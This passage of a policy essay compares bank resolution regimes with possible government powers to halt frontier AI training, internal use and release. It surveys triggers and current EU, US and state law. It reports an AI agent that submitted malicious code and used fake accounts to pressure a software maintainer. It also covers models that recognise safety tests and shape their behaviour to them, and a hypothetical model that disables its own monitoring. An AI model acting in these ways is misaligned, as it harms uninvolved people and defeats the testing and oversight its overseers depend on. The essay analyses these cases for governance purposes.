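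The descriptions include no case in which officials turned a bank's senior bonds into shares and reopened it with its former creditors as owners, as FINMA had planned for Credit Suisse. When authorities resolved a bank without public capital, they generally sold the bank or its business.

Banco Popular, a Spanish bank with assets of €147 billion, is the clearest European example. In June 2017 the European Central Bank declared that it was failing or likely to fail. The Single Resolution Board, the banking union's resolution authority, imposed losses on its shareholders and subordinated creditors and sold it to Santander. Like Credit Suisse, the bank went to a larger domestic rival, but it was sold through resolution and its shareholders got nothing.

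That same month, the Board decided that resolving Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca would not be in the public interest. Italy liquidated them under its own law and provided €4.8 billion in cash and up to €12 billion in guarantees to support the sale of their better parts. The same European rules applied to all three banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank and the use of a familiar power

American officials had far less time to prepare than FINMA did. Silicon Valley Bank had assets of about $209 billion and had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022. The FDIC was still reviewing that plan when customers withdrew more than $40 billion on Thursday 9 March and prepared to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning. California's regulator closed the bank on Friday. Signature Bank, which failed that Sunday, had never filed a plan.

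The FDIC still used its powers on both Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. It moved their business to bridge banks, removed their boards and most senior executives, and sold Signature's deposits within a week and Silicon Valley Bank's within two. Shareholders lost their investment. On 1 May the FDIC also sold First Republic to JPMorgan Chase, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $13 billion.

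One reason is that the FDIC routinely closes and sells failed banks, and its staff had rehearsed using bridge banks. Another is that it had no attractive alternative. The run on Silicon Valley Bank left no time to look for a buyer before the bank failed, whereas the Swiss had a willing one.

The FDIC first announced that depositors above the insured limit would get only part of their money within a week, but by Sunday the government feared runs on similar banks and decided to protect every depositor. The law allowed this under a "systemic risk exception", which needs approval from two-thirds of each of the FDIC and Federal Reserve boards, and then from the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president. The law also requires banks to repay the cost, which the FDIC estimated at $15.8 billion for the two failures.

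Because of the exception, large depositors may now expect protection at any bank, and those at a small bank may not get it. But Congress had decided in advance who could depart from the normal rules and who would pay, whereas the Swiss government had to write its exception during the crisis. A court later found part of the Swiss exception unconstitutional.

### What a review of statutes would have missed

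A reviewer of Swiss law in early 2023 would have found a bail-in power but no public lending facility. The government created the facility in a few days, although its absence would have looked like the most serious problem. The reviewer would probably have missed the difficulty with American securities law, and could hardly have known that FINMA would prefer almost any workable sale to a bail-in.

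Officials might prefer to improvise because they can write an emergency decree for the case in front of them, while a prepared power sets the order of losses in advance and obliges them to impose losses on people they may want to spare. Nobody had tried a bail-in on a bank of this size, so if it had started a panic, the officials would have taken the blame by Monday. The legal consequences of improvising came much later and fell partly on other people.

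Officials would have the same reasons to hesitate over a power to halt AI development. It would be drastic and untried, and the developer would probably offer a milder step, such as a voluntary pause on one training run. Officials might accept for good reasons. They would also be under less pressure to decide than bank regulators are, because a dangerous training run can continue while everyone waits for more evidence, but a bank that has run out of cash cannot open on Monday.

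Preparation might reduce the problem but wouldn't remove it. The American cases suggest that officials use a power more readily when they have practised it on smaller cases, and that the law should specify in advance who may make an exception. The Swiss case suggests that a reviewer should ask officials when they would use the power and what they would try first. The answers wouldn't be binding, but they might reveal a reluctance that a reviewer couldn't detect from the statute.

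## What a minimum list of AI halt powers would contain, and when they could be used

Officials cannot say when they would halt AI development until someone has defined what they could order. The Key Attributes provide a structure for a list of these powers, and published work on AI crises provides some of the content.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) want governments to prepare emergency powers before an AI crisis. Their paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, suggests powers to demand data quickly and to impose "temporary operational restrictions". The powers would take effect under conditions set in advance, and courts and public scrutiny would limit them. In the list below, entries marked "illustration" adapt the Key Attributes to AI and do not come from a published AI proposal.

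| Power or requirement | Nearest provision in the Key Attributes | Origin of the AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Cover developers and the operators of clouds and data centres | Scope (1) | Illustration |
| Name a responsible authority | Resolution authority (2) | Wilkinson and colleagues |
| Stop a training run | Wind-down (3.2) and run-off (3.7) | Illustration |
| Stop internal use of a model | Moratorium (3.2) | Wilkinson and colleagues, in general terms |
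| Secure the weights | Bar on creditors seizing assets (3.2) | Illustration |
| Inspect sites and demand records | Access to firms and information (2.7, 12) | Wilkinson and colleagues for data requests; illustration for site inspections |
| Direct computing suppliers | Continued supply of essential services (3.2) | Illustration |
| Set conditions for restart | Plan for leaving resolution (11.6) | Illustration |
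| Require halt plans in advance | Planning and resolvability (10, 11) | Wilkinson and colleagues for built-in off switches; otherwise illustration |

### Who would give and receive the orders

A developer could easily evade an order that bound only the company whose name is on the model. It may train the model through a subsidiary, on chips that a cloud company owns, in a building that a third firm runs. Attribute 1 deals with a similar problem by covering a bank's holding company and any unregulated company in the group that matters to the group's business. An AI law would have to reach further, because the cloud company often belongs to a different group.

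The law would also need a minimum threshold, or it would cover universities and small firms that pose little danger. It could, for example, cover only developers with more than a certain amount of computing power, which officials could check against a cloud company's bills. But that threshold would miss a small team that obtained a powerful model's weights, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

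Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the AI safety and security institutes as the authority. These government bodies already test models under agreements with developers, and they would gain a formal role in crises alongside their research. Their staff know the technology, but developers might share less with testers who could shut them down. The FSB avoids this problem in banking by requiring that the resolution authority have unimpeded access to firms. An AI authority would need the same right, because it could no longer rely on developers to share information voluntarily.

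### How a halt would work

Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run to a hardware fault. If the authority ordered a developer to stop one training run at noon, the developer would save a last copy, end the run and report that it had done so. Inspectors could then compare the report with the data centre's electricity use and the cloud company's records.

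Because the copy survives, the developer could later resume almost where it stopped, so a mistaken halt would mainly waste time and leave chips idle. If a developer rented 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a 30-day halt would waste about $144 million, or less if it found another use for the chips. Falling behind competitors could cost it much more.

A training run stopped nine-tenths of the way through leaves a saved copy of a nearly finished model, which the developer could start using the same day. The authority therefore needs separate powers over the weights and over internal use. An order to secure the weights might forbid anyone to copy, move or delete them, limit access to a few named people, and require a log of each access. Deleting the weights might sometimes be safer, but it would destroy evidence of what went wrong and make a mistaken order impossible to undo.

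An order to stop internal use would apply to the copies of a model that write code and run experiments for the developer's staff. It would need exceptions. The moratorium in attribute 3.2 suspends a failing bank's payments but exempts those to clearing houses, because stopping them would spread the bank's problems to other institutions. Stopping every copy of a model might similarly disable a safeguard, since developers typically use one advanced AI agent to watch another, as Britain's AI Security Institute explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

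If a developer refused to comply, the authority could order the developer's computing suppliers to stop serving it. A cloud company may not know what a customer is computing, but it knows how many chips the customer rents and can cut off access to them. This is the opposite of the banking power, which makes companies in a failing bank's group keep supplying it. The suppliers would want protection from claims for breach of contract. Attribute 5.3 gives similar protection to a bank's directors when they follow the resolution authority's decisions.

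The AI Security Institute's response to a failed test offers a small model for restart conditions. After one of its cybersecurity tests went wrong in July 2026, it paused its riskiest evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a reassessment of test design. The institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that by 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most evaluation work.

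Staff could tell when they had met those conditions, as they could not have with a condition like "until the model is safe". But the institute set the conditions and judged its own compliance, and a developer under a halt order should do neither.

A halt plan would record who can stop each run, where every copy of the weights is, and which customer services share the same chips. Such plans need testing, as bank authorities have learned. The FSB reports that new Brazilian rules require simulation tests, and that the Single Resolution Board issued guidance on testing in September 2025. AI drills could be unusually realistic because a developer can resume a stopped run from a saved copy. An inspector could stop a large run for an hour without warning and time the response.

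Wilkinson and colleagues also want developers to build off switches into their systems. A "kill switch" would shut down or pause a system at once. A "circuit breaker" would interrupt a model when its output met certain conditions, for example if it solved a technical problem that was preventing someone from carrying out a chemical attack.

### The objection that resolution keeps services running

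A resolution authority takes over a bank so that people can keep using their accounts, whereas a halt authority would aim to stop an activity. Someone could fairly object that the Key Attributes are a poor source for a power to stop firms because they are a guide to keeping firms going.

Most of the powers in the Key Attributes, including sales, bridge banks and bail-in, preserve a business, and a halt authority would have little use for them. But the standard also includes powers to stop activity, namely the moratorium on payments, the orderly wind-down and the insurer's run-off. Attribute 3.8 lets a resolution authority wind down operations that are not critical while others continue.

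An AI developer has operations of both kinds. A model still in training has no customers, but many people already rely on the current ones. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could bring down systems in banking, health care and food distribution. Continuity therefore matters in AI as well, because a government that switched everything off might cause a crisis.

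An order modelled on run-off would stop new training above a set size. The developer would keep its existing models available, support its customers and fix security faults. It would also keep its revenue, so it could survive a halt of several months and would have less reason to fight one in court. A moratorium is a better model for the first hours, when officials know little and want nothing to change. Wind-down would suit a project that officials had decided should never resume.

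The analogy is still partial. Officials put an insurer into run-off because it is failing, and they do so to protect its customers. A halted developer might be thriving, and the people the order protects might have no connection with it. A solvent developer halted by mistake therefore has a much better claim to compensation than the owners of a failed insurer, who can hardly complain about losing new business.

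### What would remain dangerous after a halt

A trained model, unlike an insurer's policies, does not expire, so the danger that remains depends on how much the order covers.

| Order | What continues | Main remaining dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one training run | Other runs, research, customer services | The developer moves the work into another run |
| Stop all large training runs | Research with existing models, customer services | Existing models, smaller runs, and better methods ready for the restart |
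| Stop large runs and AI-assisted research | Customer services | Misuse or malfunction of released models, theft of weights |
| Withdraw the model completely | Services that don't use the model | Copies outside the developer's control, disruption to customers |

AI-assisted research is the most awkward of these. Tom Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) describes a loop in which more capable models add to the total research effort, which then produces more capable models. A halt on large training runs blocks only the last step. Existing models could keep looking for more efficient training methods, and the developer could apply all of them when the halt ended. If the developer also kept receiving chips, a long halt might end with a larger jump in capability than the one it prevented.

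Research could continue during a halt on large training runs if it can advance without them. Davidson notes that some methods may emerge only at new scales of computing, in which case the halt would slow research too. Nobody can be sure in advance, so a standard should let the authority restrict the use of computing for research as well as for training.

The definition of training also matters. Developers can improve a finished model with further training that uses much less computing power, or by giving it better tools and more time to work on each problem. An order that covered only runs above a certain size would not prevent any of this. But an order that covered every small adjustment would stop developers from correcting dangerous behaviour in models that people were still using.

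### The point at which a bank is no longer viable

Under attribute 3.1, resolution should begin when a firm is unviable, or likely to become unviable, and has no reasonable prospect of recovery. It should start before the firm's debts exceed its assets and before all its shareholders' equity is lost. Countries should have "clear standards or suitable indicators" to guide the decision, but it remains a judgement.

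The simplified bank from the earlier examples has assets of 100 and debts of 90, so it becomes insolvent when its assets fall below 90. If the authority acts when assets reach 92, shareholders still have equity of 2 to absorb further losses. If it waits until assets reach 85, creditors or taxpayers must bear a loss of 5.

Acting at 92 is hard because nobody knows the figure is 92. Most loans have no market price, and a careful valuer might put the total anywhere from 88 to 96. A bank's viability also depends on what other people believe about it. Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements on a Wednesday, but by that Sunday its supervisor considered it no longer viable. Officials who voice doubts about a bank may start the run they feared.

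The information also arrives late, because even large banks can be slow to report their cash position. Officials also have personal reasons to wait. If they step in early, the owners of a bank that might have survived will certainly complain, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and may fall on other people.

Governments keep adjusting the test for when authorities can intervene. The Swiss government wants its financial regulator, FINMA, to be able to intervene earlier. In December 2024 Hong Kong proposed adding a public-interest condition. The FSB says this would give authorities more flexibility, but they would also have to judge whether the condition is met.

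A halt authority would face the same choice between two errors. Suppose a halt costs F whether or not the danger is real. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, D the harm it would do, and q the chance that a halt would prevent that harm. On expected cost alone, officials should halt if p × q × D is greater than F.

If F is $150 million, D is $15 billion and a halt would work half the time, officials should act once p exceeds 2 per cent. If F is $3 billion, because the developer loses its lead, p must exceed 40 per cent. The formula shows why two sensible officials with the same test results might want very different triggers. It can't settle the argument, because people disagree enormously about D.

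### Capability thresholds

One possible trigger is a model's measured ability. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it succeeds at half the time, judged by how long the task takes skilled people. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about a hundredfold in two years, and a legislature can easily take that long to pass a bill. Models could therefore be far beyond a threshold by the time the law came into force, even if the threshold looked distant when officials drafted it.

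The measurement has a margin of error too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is a little over four months of progress at the current pace, so a trigger set at a particular horizon might go off about four months early or late. An error of that size is tolerable for planning, but it would give a halted developer grounds to dispute the halt.

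The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's latest update added tasks that need judgement, and models did worse on them. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model could therefore pass a threshold for software work and still be a poor independent researcher.

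A high score on a capability test shows what a model can do but gives little evidence of whether it will do harm. Capability thresholds are therefore better suited to deciding which developers must prepare halt plans and admit inspectors than to triggering a halt. A four-month timing error matters much less for those requirements than for a halt.

### Safety tests that models recognise

A failed safety evaluation is more direct evidence of danger. Testers place a model in a situation where it could misbehave, such as a simulated workplace where it could disable its own monitoring, and count how often it does. But models increasingly detect that they are being tested, which makes the results harder to interpret.

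In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examined figures that the AI developer Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. It found them in 43 per cent of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objected that Anthropic gave little indication of how, or how much, this changed the model's behaviour.

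The AI Security Institute found that a pre-release version considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The two figures measure different things, since a model can suspect a test without acting on that suspicion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. A failure is still evidence of risk, although the developer can argue that the model took the scenario for a game. A standard might therefore let a failed test support a halt but require more than a pass to end one.

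### Measuring how far AI speeds up AI research

A speed-up in AI research could also be a trigger, since models that improve their successors might leave people less time to react. Anthropic's safety policy already has such a threshold. According to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI rather than, for example, more computing power.

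Events in 2026 show how hard such a number is to apply. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. The central estimate in a private version was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

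METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the speed-up itself. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1.8. This would have met a rule requiring progress to double mainly because of AI, but not one requiring AI alone to double it.

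On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. In a document on Mythos 5.2 dated the day before, the company had reported, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research and the document concerns a single model. A legal trigger would have to specify which one counts.

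Outsiders could hardly have determined from public information whether AI R&D was accelerating. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration becomes clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. One well-informed forecaster had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### What evaluators inside a company can see

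METR's work at Anthropic is probably the closest thing yet to a bank examination of an AI developer. METR staff saw internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

The public saw even less, because although METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Better access would therefore reduce disagreement about a trigger but not end it.

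Evaluators who work with a company's permission can still be critical. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of their review. Anthropic removed nothing, and they did not change their conclusions.

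But the company could have decided otherwise, and a government cannot base a trigger on evidence that a developer is free to withhold. An authority would need a legal right to see the unredacted material and a duty to keep it from competitors, as bank authorities have under attribute 12.

It would also need regular figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its computing power. At present each company chooses its own measures. If every large developer reported these three in the same way, officials would at least notice a sudden change.

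### A clear incident

In July 2026 the AI Security Institute gave AI agents internet access for a cybersecurity test, and some of them acted against real, uninvolved people. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code (AI Security Institute, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The attack caused no real-world harm.

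A rule requiring an immediate halt whenever a model attacks someone outside a test would be quick and leave no room for lobbying. But it would have halted Anthropic over an event in a government laboratory before anybody knew whether the model or the test was mainly at fault. The institute describes its incident as one of several across the sector, so the rule might have stopped several companies within a year. It would also give developers a strong reason not to report incidents that only they knew about.

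Officials with discretion could take a narrower step, such as stopping the model's use with open internet access. The institute did roughly this with its own tests. If the alarm proved false, some work would have been delayed by some weeks. Waiting to act could do more harm, since other users might be giving the same model the same access while officials investigated. Discretion also has a weakness here because the institute would be investigating a test it had run itself. A different body should decide in such a case.

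A clear incident is still the easiest trigger to defend. An automatic pause of perhaps three days, limited to the use that went wrong, would cause little disruption. Officials could then decide whether to extend it.

### A strong but disputed test result

Suppose testers find that a new model disables its monitoring software in five of 100 simulated tasks. The developer replies that the model had recognised the test and went along with the scenario. A second group of testers finds the behaviour in only two tasks.

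If the law required a halt at 5 per cent, only the first result would trigger it. But five failures in 100 are consistent with a true rate between about 2 and 11 per cent, so chance alone could explain the difference. Developers would also learn which tests counted and might train their models to pass them, whether or not that made the models safer.

Discretion would let officials consider what the model did as well as how often it did it. They might reasonably worry more about one careful attempt to hide evidence than about five clumsy ones. But they would face a developer with more staff, more data and a launch date to meet, and technical disputes can last for months.

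The harm from a false alarm is easy to limit at this stage, because the developer may not have released the model, in which case nobody outside the company depends on it. Delay could do serious harm if the model is already working inside the company with access to the company's code and computers. Officials could order the developer to remove that access for two weeks while a third group repeated the test, which would stop the risky use but let the company continue training.

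### A fast speed-up with no incident

Anthropic's position in November 2026 was close to this case. The company had declared its threshold met. METR thought progress had roughly doubled and had judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low.

A rule that required a halt at a factor of two would have stopped one of the world's leading developers, although no one had shown that its models were dangerous. It would also have penalised the company for measuring its own progress and letting METR in, while a competitor that measured nothing carried on. If the estimate that includes other companies' models is right, the true figure was 1.4 and the halt would have been a mistake. The halt could have lasted for months, because the company would have had no obvious way to fix a fast pace of research and get the order lifted.

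Officials with discretion would probably have done nothing, which also has a drawback. When progress is twice as fast as before, AI advances as much during a six-month inquiry as it used to in a year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, within a year. Davidson is more cautious. He accepts that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, but thinks a shortage could still slow it later.

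Because there is so much disagreement about where the trend leads, a speed-up alone seems to justify preparing for a full halt but not ordering one. Officials could require the developer to admit inspectors, rehearse its halt plan and give notice before its next large run. These steps resemble the early intervention that Switzerland wants for its banks. A false alarm would take up some of the developer's staff time and reduce its secrecy a little, but the authority would already have inspectors on site if the danger turned out to be real.

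### Activating the powers without ordering a halt

Wilkinson and colleagues want preset conditions to activate emergency powers automatically. Such a trigger could give officials the legal authority to halt a run but still let them decide whether to do so, which is close to how attribute 3.1 combines indicators with judgement.

The Credit Suisse case suggests that officials who can order a halt will often choose something milder. One possible remedy is to require them to decide within a fixed time, such as 72 hours, and to explain any refusal in writing to a legislative committee. This would make warnings harder to ignore. A halt could also lapse after, for example, 30 days unless the authority renewed it and a court confirmed that the conditions still applied, so that developers would know how long a mistaken order could last.

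The deadline for ending a halt could arrive before officials understand the model. If they needed three months, a court might let the order lapse after one for lack of evidence. The authority could reduce that risk by asking for renewal on the original grounds, without having to prove each month that the danger had grown.

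## Which halt powers governments hold today

In 2013, the FSB's reviewers compared each country's banking law with a list of powers. AI law as of December 2026 can be compared in the same way with a list of six powers: stopping a training run, stopping a developer's internal use of a model, stopping a model's release, giving orders to computing suppliers, inspecting, and acting within days.

In the table, "express" means a law written for AI gives officials the power. "General" means they could probably rely on a broader law, often one meant for emergencies. "Contested" means the power depends on a reading of the law that a developer could seriously challenge. The grades come from legal texts, so they don't show whether officials would use a power or have the staff to do so.

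| Power | EU | United States | China | Britain | South Korea | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a training run | Contested | Contested | General | General | Contested | Unclear |
| Stop internal use | Contested | Contested | General | General | Contested | Unclear |
| Stop release or public use | Express | Contested, but used in June 2026 | Express | General | Contested | Unclear |
| Direct computing suppliers | None | General for foreign customers, otherwise contested | General | General | None | Informal |
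| Inspect | Express, for documents and models | General, for information | Express, for public services | General | Express | Unclear |
| Act within days | None | Yes, under export controls | Yes | Yes, in an emergency | None | Unclear |

The American column covers federal law. The EU and South Korean columns cover only their AI laws, not the emergency powers that South Korea and the EU's member states hold separately.

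None of the six has an express power to stop training or internal use.

### The European Union's power over the market

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules. Its strictest duties for developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a level the leading developers passed some time ago.

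The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents (Article 91) and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary (Article 92). Under Article 93 it can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

A developer that refuses the Commission's request can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with sales of €50 billion, the fine could reach €1.5 billion. The duties on new models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

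Whether the Commission can stop training is much less clear. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, this exclusion covers training runs, however dangerous they look.

There are arguments for a wider reading. Article 55 makes developers assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. Under Article 52, they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life cycle as starting with its main training run. A lawyer for the AI Office could argue that a company planning to sell a model in Europe already has duties while training it, and that reducing a risk might mean pausing training.

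The developer's lawyer would answer that the exclusion is in the binding text and that the strongest measures in Article 93 all concern the market. That seems the better argument. Even the wider reading would probably not cover a model the developer never intends to sell.

Internal use raises a similar dispute. According to recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model that a company uses only for its own processes is generally not on the market, unless those processes are essential to a product or service for other people or affect people's rights. An unreleased model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe might count as essential to that product, but nobody has tested this in court.

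The Act also has no emergency procedure for these models. The Commission consults a board of member states before it evaluates a model, and it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before requesting a measure. A developer could probably delay this process for months. The Act does not let the Commission make a cloud company cut off a customer.

### How the United States took two models offline

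The United States has no federal statute for halting AI development, but its government has come closer than any other to using a halt power on a leading developer.

In a letter received on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Tech Policy Press. ABC News reported the shutdown within seven hours of the letter's arrival (*Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026).

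The immediate cause was reportedly a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The order lasted eighteen days. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns, as Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Lawyers disagree about whether the order was legal, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons. A former State Department legal adviser writing for Just Security thought the likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Officials have often used such "is-informed" letters to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's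 Claude Mythos 5*, a less authoritative source, reports that the letter relied on a different part of the Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

Rozenshtein called the authority plausible but the facts unclear. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more doubtful. Export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. A chatbot's answer could count as a release if it contained controlled technology. But the department restricted the models themselves and did not specify which controlled technology they might disclose. It may have been trying to prevent future answers, but its own export bureau has said that potential access alone is not a release. The essay suggests that the department's legal position might have been stronger if it had first added the models to its list of controlled items.

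The department withdrew the order before any court settled the question. Anthropic's compliance shows that a developer may obey a doubtful order at once, perhaps to avoid a dispute with the government over national security on a Friday evening, but not that a court would have upheld the order.

Export controls also cover only part of what a halt would need to. American staff could have kept training the next model and using the two restricted ones in their research. Losing every foreign researcher would have slowed them down, since AI companies employ many, but it is unclear how an export control order could forbid an American company from training a model in America with American staff.

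### Emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act

The president has broader powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. After declaring a national emergency, the president can block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreigner has an interest. Courts have read "interest" broadly, and large AI companies have foreign investors and customers, so this condition may be easy to meet.

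The requirement that the threat come wholly or substantially from abroad is harder to meet. It covers a foreign company renting American chips, and a 2021 executive order under the Act already allows the Commerce Department to restrict foreign customers of American cloud companies. But it hardly covers an American model that starts behaving dangerously in an American data centre.

The Act also exempts "informational materials" such as books and films. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked orders against the video app TikTok, and an AI developer could argue that a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs, although it lets the president "regulate" imports. A court that reads the Act this closely might not find a power to stop AI training either.

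US presidents have mostly used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to get things made. It lets the government put its own orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. The regulations under the act come closer to a halt power than its better-known parts do, because they describe a "directive" that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular facilities.

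Officials might use a directive to move chips from a training run to defence work. They would have to show that this promoted national defence, and the Act limits their control over goods on the civilian market to scarce and critical materials. If the chips then sat idle, a judge would probably recognise that the real purpose was to stop the run. Most of the Act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so they might have lapsed when officials suddenly need them.

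The Act is more useful for inspection, because it lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023, President Biden used this power in an executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after about fifteen months.

A president could try to order a halt without a statute authorizing it. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, but the Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not given him that power.

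### State laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but no official can order a developer to stop.

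An earlier bill would have gone further by requiring developers, before they began training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text closer to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027. It creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and so has staff familiar with bank resolution.

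Politicians in both states considered something close to a halt power but settled for reporting duties. These duties would still help an authority that had a halt power, because it would hear of a serious incident within days.

### Amodei's outline and the reply to it

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a federal law that would go much further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace across the industry.

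In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that Amodei's testing principle would let the government block the release, internal use and internal training of frontier models that present "an unacceptable risk to the public". Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.

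This request goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which in June asked for a power to "block or deter" deployment of dangerous models but no equivalent power over training. Amodei now also wants blocking decisions to follow a defined administrative process, so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. He may well have had the unpublished order of 12 June in mind.

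Amodei's speed limit would work differently from a halt. A developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model internally to help build the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). The wait would apply automatically to every qualifying model, so officials would not have to determine whether a model is dangerous, which is the decision they find hardest.

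Of the six powers in the table, the outline covers training, internal use, release and inspection. As Stanton reports it, the outline includes no power over cloud companies and no deadline for urgent decisions. A careful administrative process might also take too long if a model was already misbehaving. The usual solution, which the Key Attributes adopt for banks, is to let officials act first and have a court review the decision soon afterwards.

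David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that audits and similar duties are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but businesses that adapt many small models for their own use could not. VandeHei and Allen respond that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly ones that anybody can download and alter.

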